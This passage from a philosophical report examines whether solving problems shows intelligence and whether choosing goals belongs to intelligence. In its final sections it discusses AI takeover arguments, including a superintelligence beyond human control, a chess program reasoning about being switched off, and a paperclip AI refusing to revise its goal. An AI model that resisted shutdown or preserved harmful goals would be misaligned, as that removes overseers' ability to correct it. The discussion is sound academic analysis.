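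Another response is to redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an "exponential explosion of search", the kind of growth that makes the table so large. Newell and Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion. Block objected that the new definition concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also objected that it is unclear. If an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may also become unmanageable on long enough tasks. If the system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, a version of the table that saves memory cleverly might qualify.

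A defender of step 1 can accept the first objection, because independence was always partly about how the solver got its answer. The second is harder to answer, but to save that much memory, the programmers would have to replace millions of entries with rules that generate replies when needed, such as a rule for adding any two numbers in place of a list of sums. The more entries they replaced, the more the machine would have to work out, and the less obvious it would be that it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

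### Following rules without understanding

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that working by rules is not enough either. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. He uses an English rule book to look up which characters to pass back, and his answers read like a native speaker's although he understands none of them. A computer running a program also handles symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still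 not understand a word. Defenders of the systems reply can respond that his head would then contain a second process that does understand Chinese, and that questioning the man in English would not detect it.

The argument bears on step 1 only if intelligence requires understanding. Suppose someone passes in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with instructions in Chinese, and the rule book contains a general method for letter sums but no answers. After several hours of shuffling characters, the man sends back the right digits. Nobody gave him the answer, so something in the room seems to have solved the problem, whether or not anything there understood it. Block did not think the man's ignorance settles whether the whole system is intelligent. In his view, some systems with a symbol-shuffling person inside would be intelligent, depending on whether their inner states affect one another as our mental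 states do.

In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan gives the example of students who get the answer to a mathematics problem by blindly following the procedure they learned. They don't seem to deserve much praise. But most exams mix several kinds of problem, and a student who has to recognise which procedure a question needs is not following one blindly.

### People's share of the work

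Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a related complaint about real systems, unlike the imaginary table and Chinese Room. He argues that language models succeed because people have already solved most of the problem, and he calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". He compares giving the model credit to congratulating a marathon runner who drove almost all the way and walked over the finish line. People select the problems and supply the training text, the design of the network, the method of turning words into numbers, the training task, the feedback on answers and the prompt. He credits the machine only with *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical settings to reduce its errors.

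Roitblat's clearest example involves Bongard problems. Each shows two sets of six drawings, and the solver has to say what the drawings in one set have in common that those in the other set lack. The feature could be almost anything visible. In 2018, Kharagorgiev got a neural network he had trained on a million images, built from 24 basic kinds of shape, to do fairly well on a simplified version. The network saw five drawings from each set and had to choose which of two further drawings belonged with the first set. Roitblat says most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's, since turning an open question into a choice between two pictures was the difficult part. That seems fair, because the problem the network solved was much easier than the original.

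Roitblat borrows Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and contrasts well-structured problems with *insight problems*, which can be solved only by finding a new way to look at them. His example is the mutilated checkerboard. A checkerboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, will cover it. If someone cuts off two opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try every arrangement and, if none worked, eventually establish that the answer is no. A full board alone has more than 12 million arrangements.

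Someone with the right insight doesn't need to search through arrangements. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and the task is impossible. The same argument works for a board of a thousand squares by a thousand, where trying every arrangement would be hopeless. Roitblat thinks current models can repeat insights from their training text but could not reach new ones, and that they can't switch to a new approach unless somebody designed them to.

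Roitblat's list leaves out the calculation in which any solving would happen. Gradient descent is how a model learns. When someone later gives it a problem, the settings normally stay fixed and the model runs a long calculation that turns the question into an answer. The list is also misleading because it counts the adjustment of the settings but ignores the result. Engineers choose the method of adjustment, but they don't choose the values of the settings or know in advance what procedures those values will produce, much as Ashby did not know which settings would steady his homeostat.

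The other problem is that people also rely heavily on earlier work, by evolution and by their teachers. We should judge a solver by how much of the particular problem remained when the solver started on it, as with the bus planner who learned a scheduling technique at college. Kharagorgiev's network had little left to do, whereas a model that receives an unfamiliar problem in its original wording may have nearly everything left.

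Prompts are a borderline case. Roitblat discusses a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers spent considerable time on the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors using the model had a few minutes to write theirs. Roitblat concludes that the trial compared prompts. He is probably right that the prompt explains much of the difference between the model alone and the doctors using it. But a prompt used for many patients doesn't contain any patient's diagnosis.

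Roitblat also argues that inferring intelligence from success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Intelligence would produce right answers, but so would an answer key. He compares this to missing cookies, since their absence doesn't show who took them. This is correct as deductive logic, but the inference can still be reasonable, depending on how likely the alternatives are. If a child has crumbs on his shirt, people are usually right to suspect him, even without proof.

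In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver works out a hidden rule from examples of coloured grids. Roitblat suggests that people could generate every pattern that fits the test's constraints and label each with its rule, so that the model would only report what the labellers had decided. Even a three-by-three grid with ten colours has a billion versions, and a thirty-by-thirty grid, the largest the test allows, has 10⁹⁰⁰. The constraints would exclude most of these, but Roitblat doesn't show that few enough would remain for people to label. Without that, his explanation seems to have the same problem as Block's table, which is possible in principle but too large to build.

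### Same answers, different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus combine several of these doubts in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their 2026 reply to the *Nature* comment. They argue, roughly, that the case for machine intelligence rests on performance, which doesn't tell us which process is at work because quite different processes can produce the same performance. They add that other evidence suggests the models' process differs from ours and is less reliable. They conclude that high scores are not enough to establish general intelligence.

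The reply illustrates the second point with a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen. According to the reply, this does not show that the pigeons could form abstractions or reason flexibly outside the task.

Perhaps solving problems does not show even minimal intelligence, but the pigeons are an odd example to use for that claim. They could not have memorised the answers for new photographs, so they had learned something that applied to unfamiliar cases. We shouldn't dismiss this just because they learned it by association. Halina argues that researchers have drawn too sharp a line between intelligent animals and mechanical ones, and that associative learning supports flexible behaviour in complicated ways.

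The reply cites Loru and colleagues (2025), who asked people and language models to judge how reliable various news sources were. The two groups' final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the question mentioned the uncertainty. This is good evidence that the models use a different process and have a real weakness, but it isn't evidence that their process contains no intelligence, just as the Martians' unusual psychology wouldn't be evidence that they had none.

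More damaging evidence comes from medical tests, where Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models could stay accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A system that gives the right diagnosis without the information the diagnosis depends on must have used some other clue, perhaps one that the test's designers left in by accident. The score is then weak evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure.

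The reply also says that current systems depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. Formulating a task leaves the solving to the system, unless the formulation gives away the method. But a person who picks out the one good answer from a hundred bad ones has done much of the solving, because the skill lies in rejecting the wrong candidates, as with Ashby's doodling child. Anyone who reports that a machine solved a problem should therefore say how many attempts it made and who decided which one was right.

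These arguments count more against full intelligence than against minimal intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mostly ask whether the models are flexible, general and reliable. A system could fall well short on all three and still have solved a few problems by itself.

### Judging people, judging machines

Chen and colleagues counter these doubts by pointing out that we judge other people by their behaviour too, so fairness seems to require judging machines the same way.

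Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, denies that the two cases are alike. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, and that to claim they have general intelligence, we would need to see behaviour the mechanism can't explain.

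That standard is too strict. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists could explain every human sentence by the activity of brain cells. A full account of how something works may explain how it is intelligent. Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next piece of text also does not explain how it does so. To predict the last line of a detective story, which names the murderer, the model may have to work out who did it.

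Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers designed language models to produce text that looks intelligent, so using that appearance as a test of intelligence is circular. He says a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law. The objection is fair for conversation, where sounding right is most of the task. But Salvaggio exempts computer code, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The same applies to any problem whose solution other people can check, such as finding a valid proof.

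Fair treatment also allows more checking than Chen and colleagues suggest. Examiners don't inspect students' brains, but they do take away their phones, change the questions every year and sometimes ask a suspiciously good student to explain an answer aloud. These precautions matter because behaviour is good evidence of ability only when the obvious ways of cheating are ruled out. A machine trained on much of the internet could succeed because the answers were in its training data, so the best test uses unpublished problems.

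There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, too many to store the product of each, so a program that correctly multiplies pairs chosen at random isn't looking up the answers. But a simple calculator program can do this using a method its programmers supplied. Solving new problems of a familiar kind therefore shows that a program hasn't just memorized the answers, but not that it worked out the method itself.

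Unsolved problems are a tougher test, since there is no known answer to store and perhaps no known procedure for finding one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that language models have produced correct proofs for some of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They play this down on the grounds that some of these problems remained open because few people had looked at them, and that mathematicians such as Terence Tao see the proofs mainly as the product of rapid search and recombination of existing techniques.

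Both points may be right, but neither bears on whether the machine has minimal intelligence. An obscure problem still has to be solved, and nobody had an answer to give the machine. Most human mathematicians also spend their careers recombining existing techniques. Provided that people did not do the sifting, the proofs are harder to explain away than an exam score. A later section covers how current systems perform on unpublished problems.

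### What the objections attack

The chicken, the Turk, Jones and the table are not independent, and neither is a model that has memorised a benchmark. Roitblat's argument, where it succeeds, shows that some solvers were less independent than they looked. These points affect how many systems qualify under step 1, but they don't refute it, because it attributes minimal intelligence only to *independent* solvers.

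This defence can define "working out the answer" without appealing to intelligence, which would make step 1 true by definition. An independent solver starts without the answer, takes in information about the problem, and goes through steps that would have led it to a different answer if the problem had been different. The table doesn't meet this condition because it has every answer before anyone asks a question.

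Two of the objections apply even to systems that meet this condition, so they challenge the claim that solving problems shows intelligence. Searle's objection is that a rule-follower with no stored answers may solve letter sums independently and understand nothing. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires understanding should therefore reject step 1. People who use "intelligence" to mean what a system can work out and do have no reason to reject it on these grounds.

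A computer can also solve a problem independently by brute force. Suppose it tries every arrangement of dominoes on the damaged checkerboard. It starts without the answer, and it would report success if the dominoes could cover the board. Yet it shows none of the selectiveness that Ashby, like Newell and Simon, identified with intelligence. It would use the same method on a million-square board, where trying every arrangement is hopeless.

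A defender of step 1 can say that the computer has a trace of intelligence, as a slime mould may. But it seems better to amend the step so that minimal intelligence requires solving some problems independently *and* with much less search than trying every possibility. This fits Minsky's reason for refusing to call evolution intelligent, that it is so slow. It also excludes the domino program without requiring a machine to think as people do. The amended condition is a matter of degree. Deep Blue falls somewhere in the middle, because it examined enormous numbers of chess positions but could never have examined them all.

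## Whether choosing a problem is itself problem solving

A town council that can pay for only one repair has a problem in Newell and Simon's sense. It starts with no repair chosen, it can get estimates, compare repairs and rule some out, and its goal is to choose the repair that would do the most good. If this is right, choosing a problem is itself a problem to solve, and a definition of intelligence as problem solving already covers it.

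Even with this reduction, some forms of the sufficiency claim would fail. A program that only makes bus timetables can't solve the council's problem, so it would still lack problem selection. But step 2 of the four-step argument would no longer list two separate requirements, because selecting a problem would be one of the many kinds of problem that generality covers.

Herbert Simon defended the reduction in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology* in 1988 against Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who co-wrote the art-student study that Sawyer describes. Much of their argument was about a computer program called BACON.

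### BACON and the planets

BACON, which Simon developed with Pat Langley and others, searched for laws in tables of numbers. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a version that uses a few simple rules to detect constant values and trends and to define new quantities from old ones. This version rediscovered the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit.

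Suppose researchers give the program three planets, with distances D of 1, 4 and 9 and periods P of 1, 8 and 27. (These are simplified figures that make the arithmetic easy.) Three rules are enough:

- If a quantity has the same value for every planet, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises while the other falls, multiply them.

| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
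|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First planet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second planet | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Third planet | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

The distance D and the period P rise together, so the program forms D/P, which falls. D rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises. It then multiplies D/P by D²/P for the same reason and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, as Kepler found.

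Nobody stored this answer in BACON or told it to try cubes and squares. If the periods had been 1, 16 and 81, it would have stopped one step earlier, at D²/P. It also needed very little search. So BACON solved a problem independently, in the sense this report uses.

Its authors, however, had already decided that the motion of the planets was worth studying. They had put each planet's distance and period in the table and left out other properties, such as colour and brightness. They had also written the rules, which look for a law in the form of a constant. BACON.3 could discover that a variable was irrelevant and ignore it, but only if somebody had supplied that variable. Its authors also knew that there was a law to find, which Kepler did not, and they used different figures from the ones available to him.

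*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which researchers gave 14 people the planetary data BACON had used, without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. This supports Simon's view that the program resembles human problem solving. Finding the law was not trivial, since most of the group failed even though somebody else had picked the right numbers. But the four who succeeded didn't know they were doing astronomy, so their success doesn't show that they would have thought of Kepler's question.

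### The exchange of 1988

Csikszentmihalyi (1988), in *Motivation and Creativity*, attacked the claim that creative thinking is only the kind of problem solving that programs like BACON do. He thought these programs began from unrealistic conditions and that their makers had confused rationality with the whole of human thought. Simon replied in the same issue, and Csikszentmihalyi (2014) reprints his own answer to that reply in *The Systems Model of Creativity*.

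Csikszentmihalyi quotes Simon as saying that creativity, including the discovery of new problems, is "problem solving of a normal kind". One of Simon's examples was the biochemist Hans Krebs, who had to design a research programme when he took up a new academic post. Simon counted this as a problem to solve, and one heuristic for it was to use whatever comparative advantage one has. He took another heuristic, watching for phenomena that violate one's expectations, from Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. These rules help a scientist choose what to work on, much as "take the most constrained column next" helps someone solve a letter sum.

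Csikszentmihalyi objected that BACON found regularities only in data that its programmers had selected because they knew the regularities were there, and that it could describe regularities only because the programmers had given it that ability. The first objection is correct, as the planetary example shows. The second is too broad, since it would also apply to Kepler, who learned his mathematics from other people.

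He also compared BACON to a forger who makes an exact copy of a Rembrandt. The two paintings may show equal skill, but only Rembrandt's introduced something new. This is a reasonable point about creativity, which in Csikszentmihalyi's view depends on history and on other people's judgement, but a weaker one about intelligence. Someone who worked out Kepler's law today, without having heard of it, would not be original but would still have reasoned well. The forger also had the finished painting to copy, whereas BACON did not have the law.

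Csikszentmihalyi then argued that a creative computer would have to choose among ill-defined concerns, rank problems by interest and importance, and be able to refuse a problem. BACON did none of this. But Simon could agree that BACON didn't choose its problems and still maintain that choosing is problem solving, if some other program could choose problems with rules like Krebs's. Csikszentmihalyi thought programs might eventually replicate creative processes if their makers built in these features.

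Csikszentmihalyi observed that many brilliant graduate students arrive after 17 years of training in solving problems, but few of them ever isolate an important new one. He suggested that finding and solving problems might need opposite, or at least unrelated, strategies. This is an objection to treating the choice of a problem as problem solving, though he admitted that hard evidence was scarce.

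Even if he was right about the students, finding a problem could still be a kind of problem solving. Chess and boiler repair are both problem solving, yet a chess master may be hopeless at repairing a boiler. The students would show that practice on assigned problems is poor training for choosing one's own. An excellent record on assigned problems would then be weak evidence of how well somebody chooses problems, even if choosing them is a kind of problem solving.

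Csikszentmihalyi also accused Simon of winning by stretching the definition of problem solving to cover the discovery of problems. This is a real risk, because if "solving" covers everything that anyone does for a purpose, the claim that choosing a problem is solving one is true by definition but uninformative. Reducing choosing to solving is informative only if someone can describe a procedure that starts with many possible problems and picks one.

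### AM and interesting mathematics

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, chose its own tasks in elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and kept a list of things to do next, such as finding examples of a concept or making it more general. Each task had reasons attached, which AM combined into a numerical score for how interesting the task was. It did the task with the highest score, which usually produced new concepts and new tasks, and then chose again from the list.

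For example, once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, one of its rules was to look at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. Numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM later conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, as 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, though it could not prove this. Nobody had told it to study primes, so it seems to have selected a good topic by calculation, as Simon's view would predict.

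In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a less flattering explanation of why AM had appeared to work. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new concepts by altering those programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small alterations often produced something mathematically meaningful. For example, a program can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on. Deleting the comparison of the items leaves a program that tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

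AM's choices therefore looked good partly because many of its options were good. Someone who orders at random in an excellent restaurant will usually eat well. By contrast, Ashby's "appropriate selection" is impressive when most of the options are worthless. AM's scores may still have helped, but we can't tell how much from its discoveries alone. One could test this by running the program with random scores and seeing whether it still reached the primes.

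Lenat had also written the rules for what counts as interesting, and AM could not write new ones. As its concepts moved further from the sets and lists it had started with, the old rules became less useful. A mathematician in the same position might have changed her mind about what was worth pursuing.

### PowerPlay

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much more general method. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, began from the observation that babies seem to become good at solving problems by playing. They invent small tasks, such as finding out what happens when they move their fingers, and get bored once they know the answer. PowerPlay is a framework for a program that trains itself in a similar way. It begins with some initial solver, which may be able to do almost nothing, and repeats the following loop:

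1. A search method produces a candidate program and gives it a limited amount of time.
2. The candidate invents a task, together with a test of whether a solver has done it.
3. The candidate makes a modified version of the current solver.
4. The candidate tries to show that the current solver can't do the new task, that the modified solver can, and that the modified solver can still do every task from earlier rounds.
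5. If this fails, the search moves on to another candidate. If it succeeds, the task joins the list, the modified solver replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

An early task might be to copy a pattern, which qualifies because the solver can't do it yet. Once the solver has learned to copy patterns in general, further copying tasks no longer qualify, and the search has to find another kind of task, such as telling whether an image contains a black pixel or shows a cow. Doing an old task faster or with less memory can also count as a new task.

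PowerPlay looks for the simplest task that the solver can't yet do, where "simplest" means quickest to find, including the time needed to invent the task, solve it and run the checks. One version gives each L-bit candidate program a fraction 2^(−L) of the current time limit. If the limit is 1,024 steps, a 3-bit candidate gets 128 steps, a 10-bit candidate gets one, and an 11-bit candidate has to wait until the limit doubles. The first candidate to succeed therefore tends to be short and quick to check.

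The checks could become very slow, because the list of old tasks keeps growing. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the solver each task uses, so the program rechecks only the tasks a modification might affect. This also makes the search favour new skills that leave most of the old ones unchanged.

PowerPlay is better evidence for the reduction than AM, because it treats the choice of a task as an explicit search with a definite test for success. Schmidhuber suggests giving that search to the solver. The solver would read a description of the search's goal and propose both a suitable new task and a modification to itself that lets it do the task. That way, it would choose its problems using the same abilities it uses to solve them.

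PowerPlay's weakness is that its criteria for choosing a task don't include whether the task matters. A task qualifies if it is new and the system can learn to solve it, and the search favours whichever task is quickest to add. If PowerPlay ran the water company's repairs, it might ignore the loss of pressure at the hospital and learn to fix an unfamiliar valve on a pipe that supplies nobody, because that was quicker.

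Schmidhuber acknowledges part of this. He calls the search greedy and says that a supply of easy tasks may keep the program from learning hard ones, at least for a while. Inventing its own tasks may even slow the program down on tasks given from outside. He also notes that the program's behaviour depends on the search method and the range of possible tasks and solvers, all of which a designer has to set up.

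### Machines that write their own exercises

Most machine-learning research leaves the definition of the problem to people. Zhang (2021), in *Problem Learning*, proposes automating that step too. In his notation, a problem consists of a set of questions Q, a set of possible answers A and a metric M that scores solutions. A solution assigns an answer to every question. Problem learning means finding combinations of Q, A and M that make "valid" and "ethical" problems.

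Suppose a program has already been given two problems, labeling images as cats, dogs or horses and labeling sentences with one of six emotions. It can create a new problem by keeping the images and pairing the two sets of labels, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 possible answers, such as "happy cat" and "angry dog". Zhang calls this a toy example and hopes programs can do much more in science. For example, a program might detect that a certain combination of particles in a physics experiment doesn't behave as existing theory predicts, and propose it for study.

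Zhang also conjectures a trade-off between posing and solving. An open question is easier to raise than one with a list of possible answers, but harder to solve because the solver has to find the possible answers too.

Zhang says that a valid problem should normally be solvable and acceptable in its social setting, and that an ethical one should not harm people or treat them unfairly. For example, he suggests excluding the prediction of someone's sexual orientation and handling the prediction of life expectancy with extreme care. These conditions remove bad problems but don't identify important ones. Counting the grey pixels in photographs of horses is solvable and harmless, but nobody needs it done. Zhang does say that an ideal system would explain why a problem is worth solving, which requires some standard of worth.

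In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues described Absolute Zero, a language model that both invents programming exercises and tries to solve them. The exercises can ask for the output of a short program, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits some examples. A computer checks the answers by running the code, so no person has to write or mark the exercises.

The model gets no reward for inventing an exercise that it never solves. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus its success rate, so it gets 0.875 for an exercise that it solves in one attempt out of eight, and nothing for one that it always solves. This pushes the model towards inventing exercises that are hard but possible. On tests of coding and mathematics, it did better overall than comparable models that were trained on tens of thousands of examples prepared by people.

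This is good evidence that a machine can choose useful practice for itself. But the underlying model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and it chose only among exercises that a computer could check by running them. The designers also decided which rule to use for choosing tasks, and the rules in PowerPlay and Absolute Zero are nearly opposite. PowerPlay looks for the easiest task that the solver can't yet do, while Absolute Zero rewards the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes do.

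### The regress of criteria

Each of these systems, like the council, solves the problem of choosing only after somebody has said what makes a choice good. Suppose the buses carry 4,000 people a day, the leaking roof affects 300 pupils, and the blocked drain creates a small chance of a flood that could kill someone. If the council wants to help the most people, it should repair the bus service. If it wants to prevent the worst outcome, it should clear the drain, and if it puts children first, it should mend the roof.

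Once the council has a criterion, choosing a repair is problem solving, and it may be difficult because, for example, somebody has to estimate the risk of a flood. But without a criterion, there is no test for a correct choice and therefore no problem in Newell and Simon's sense.

The council could treat the choice of a criterion as another problem, and decide to use whichever criterion most voters would accept. But that is itself a criterion, and someone could ask why the voters' opinion should settle the matter when the drain will also protect people who are too young to vote. Any answer will appeal to a further criterion, which can be questioned in the same way. Either this continues forever and the council never repairs anything, or it returns to an earlier criterion, or it stops at a criterion that the council did not arrive at by solving a problem.

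So choosing a problem can't be reduced entirely to problem solving. Solving always starts with a goal, and although that goal may come from solving an earlier problem, the first goal can't.

Machines may really choose their problems even though their criteria come from their designers, because human criteria also come from outside. If inheriting criteria ruled out choosing, no person would ever have chosen a problem. AM used Lenat's rules about what is interesting, and Absolute Zero used its designers' reward. Similarly, evolution made people dislike pain and care about their children, and their upbringing taught them much of the rest. The councillor who puts children first probably didn't reach that view by comparing every possible view.

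This reply seems right about where criteria come from, but people have many criteria, which often conflict, and they can use some to revise others. A councillor may have grown up believing that the town centre should always come first. If she notices that this leaves the poorest streets without drains year after year, her sense of fairness may lead her to give up that belief. She would still be relying on one of her criteria, but she would have changed how she chooses problems. AM could not revise its rules about what is interesting in this way.

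Csikszentmihalyi says that a creative computer must be able to override its programs. The most sensible reading may be that it must be able to revise one of its criteria in the light of the others, since neither a computer nor a person can act independently of everything that determines what they do. A machine could have several criteria and a way of revising them like this, and the regress gives no reason to think that only people can.

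### What the reduction leaves out

Most problems are chosen as a means to some further aim. The council wants to clear the drain to prevent a flood, and it wants to prevent a flood to keep people safe. Likewise, the machine that turned to the hospital's water supply before the noisy valve could work out which fault to repair first, given the aim of protecting people from harm. A system that has such an aim and the relevant facts but still chooses badly is failing to solve a problem. This kind of problem selection is part of generality, so step 2 doesn't need to list it separately.

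The remaining case is a choice among *final goals*, things wanted for their own sake. Two people might agree about every fact, while one cares most about preventing suffering and the other cares most about preserving beautiful buildings. Getting better at finding means won't help either of them decide which goal to prefer. If they argue, one of them may realize that he has overlooked something he already cares about. But if their goals still differ after that, they have no further goal they could use to settle the matter.

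The retired translator, who could not see that anything was more urgent than anything else, might therefore have either of two difficulties. Perhaps she cares more about her sister's life than about a dry ceiling, but can't work out that she should deal with her sister's illness before the leaking roof. Then her problem solving has failed, and we would naturally say that her intelligence is impaired. Or perhaps she understands exactly what each choice would lead to and doesn't prefer any outcome to any other. Better problem solving would not help her then, because she has no final goal that would make one choice better than another.

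## Whether choosing goals belongs to intelligence or to motivation

The retired translator who prefers no outcome to any other lacks something important, but it may not be part of her intelligence. A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore admit that people choose their final goals and that solving problems doesn't explain the choice, but attribute it to motivation. If the defender is right, step 2 of the four-step argument is wrong to require choosing final goals for full intelligence.

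### Hume on means and ends

The classic version of this view comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. For example, a merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to pay what he owes. Arithmetic gives him the total, but it doesn't make him want to pay. More generally, reasoning can show us what causes what, but this matters only to someone who already cares about the causes or effects.

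Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions". By passions he meant all desires and emotions, including calm ones such as kindness to children. He thought people mistake the calm ones for reason because they disturb the mind so little.

Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable in only two ways. It may depend on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit because he wrongly thinks it tastes delicious, and stops wanting it when he learns the truth. Or the person may choose means that won't achieve what he wants. Hume therefore held that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

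In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume made a similar point about where reasons end. A man who exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, Hume says, he can't give a reason. The town council's regress of criteria would also stop at something people want for its own sake.

On Hume's view, people can still use reason to choose most problems, because they choose most of them as means to other ends. His conclusion is about reason, so it applies to intelligence only if the two are the same.

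### Goals as a separate axis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to intelligence. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. (Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other.) In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that an artificial mind could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

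Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The thesis is then hard to deny, since good planning can serve almost any goal. But this definition already excludes the choice of final goals, so the thesis can't show that choosing them isn't part of intelligence. Definitions based on success across a wide range of tasks have the same limitation. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) observes that measuring intelligence this way already treats it as separable from goals.

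The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the move from this possibility to much stronger conclusions about how likely AI is to be hostile. Similarly, even if a brilliant sand-counter could exist without the ability to judge goals, that ability might still be part of human intelligence.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent, because he may be excellent at planning.

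That seems right, but the man could also understand the objection that pain hurts just as much on Tuesdays. Understanding it takes intelligence, even if it doesn't change what he wants.

### Kant on setting ends

Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, thought that reason can determine our ends, or goals, as well as the means to them. He thought reason requires each of us to adopt our own perfection and other people's happiness as ends, so someone who would let the world perish to avoid a scratch is acting against reason. He also thought that the power to set oneself an end distinguishes humans from other animals. An employer can make someone work for the employer's ends, but can't force her to adopt those ends as her own.

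This doesn't by itself make choosing goals part of intelligence. Kant regarded setting an end as an act of freedom, and a clever person may use that freedom badly. A Kantian, like a follower of Scheler, could say that a mere problem solver lacks something distinctively human without saying that it lacks intelligence.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

A more direct argument for including goals comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The two philosophers were criticising a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, which they set out like this:

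1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The second is about instrumental intelligence. The conclusion follows only if one of these senses makes both premises true, and they argue that neither does.

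If both premises are about general intelligence, the second is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Even someone brought up to care only about making paperclips could come to doubt that it was worthwhile. An intellect that exceeds ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Then the first is doubtful, because even a superhuman chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody turns it off. People do this easily. An adult playing chess with a young child may remember that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

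Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. They think that if a machine can take a wide enough view to consider its power supply and its opponents' psychology, it would be arbitrary to say it couldn't also consider whether winning matters.

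The general who withdraws still wants to win the war, and the adult who loses on purpose already cared about the child's enjoyment. Both choose well among means, or among goals they already have, which Hume would call the work of reason. Neither example shows that intelligence includes reflection on *final* goals, so the case for including it depends mainly on the observation that people engage in it.

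### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the argument about AI a few months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligent agent might hold on to a terrible goal. It might (1) be unable to reflect on its goals, (2) be able to but never do so, (3) reflect on them but never revise them, or (4) revise them but not act on the revised ones. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can, by definition, do any kind of thinking that people can. He rejects the fourth because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves the second open and relies on the third.

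Suppose an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only criterion for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

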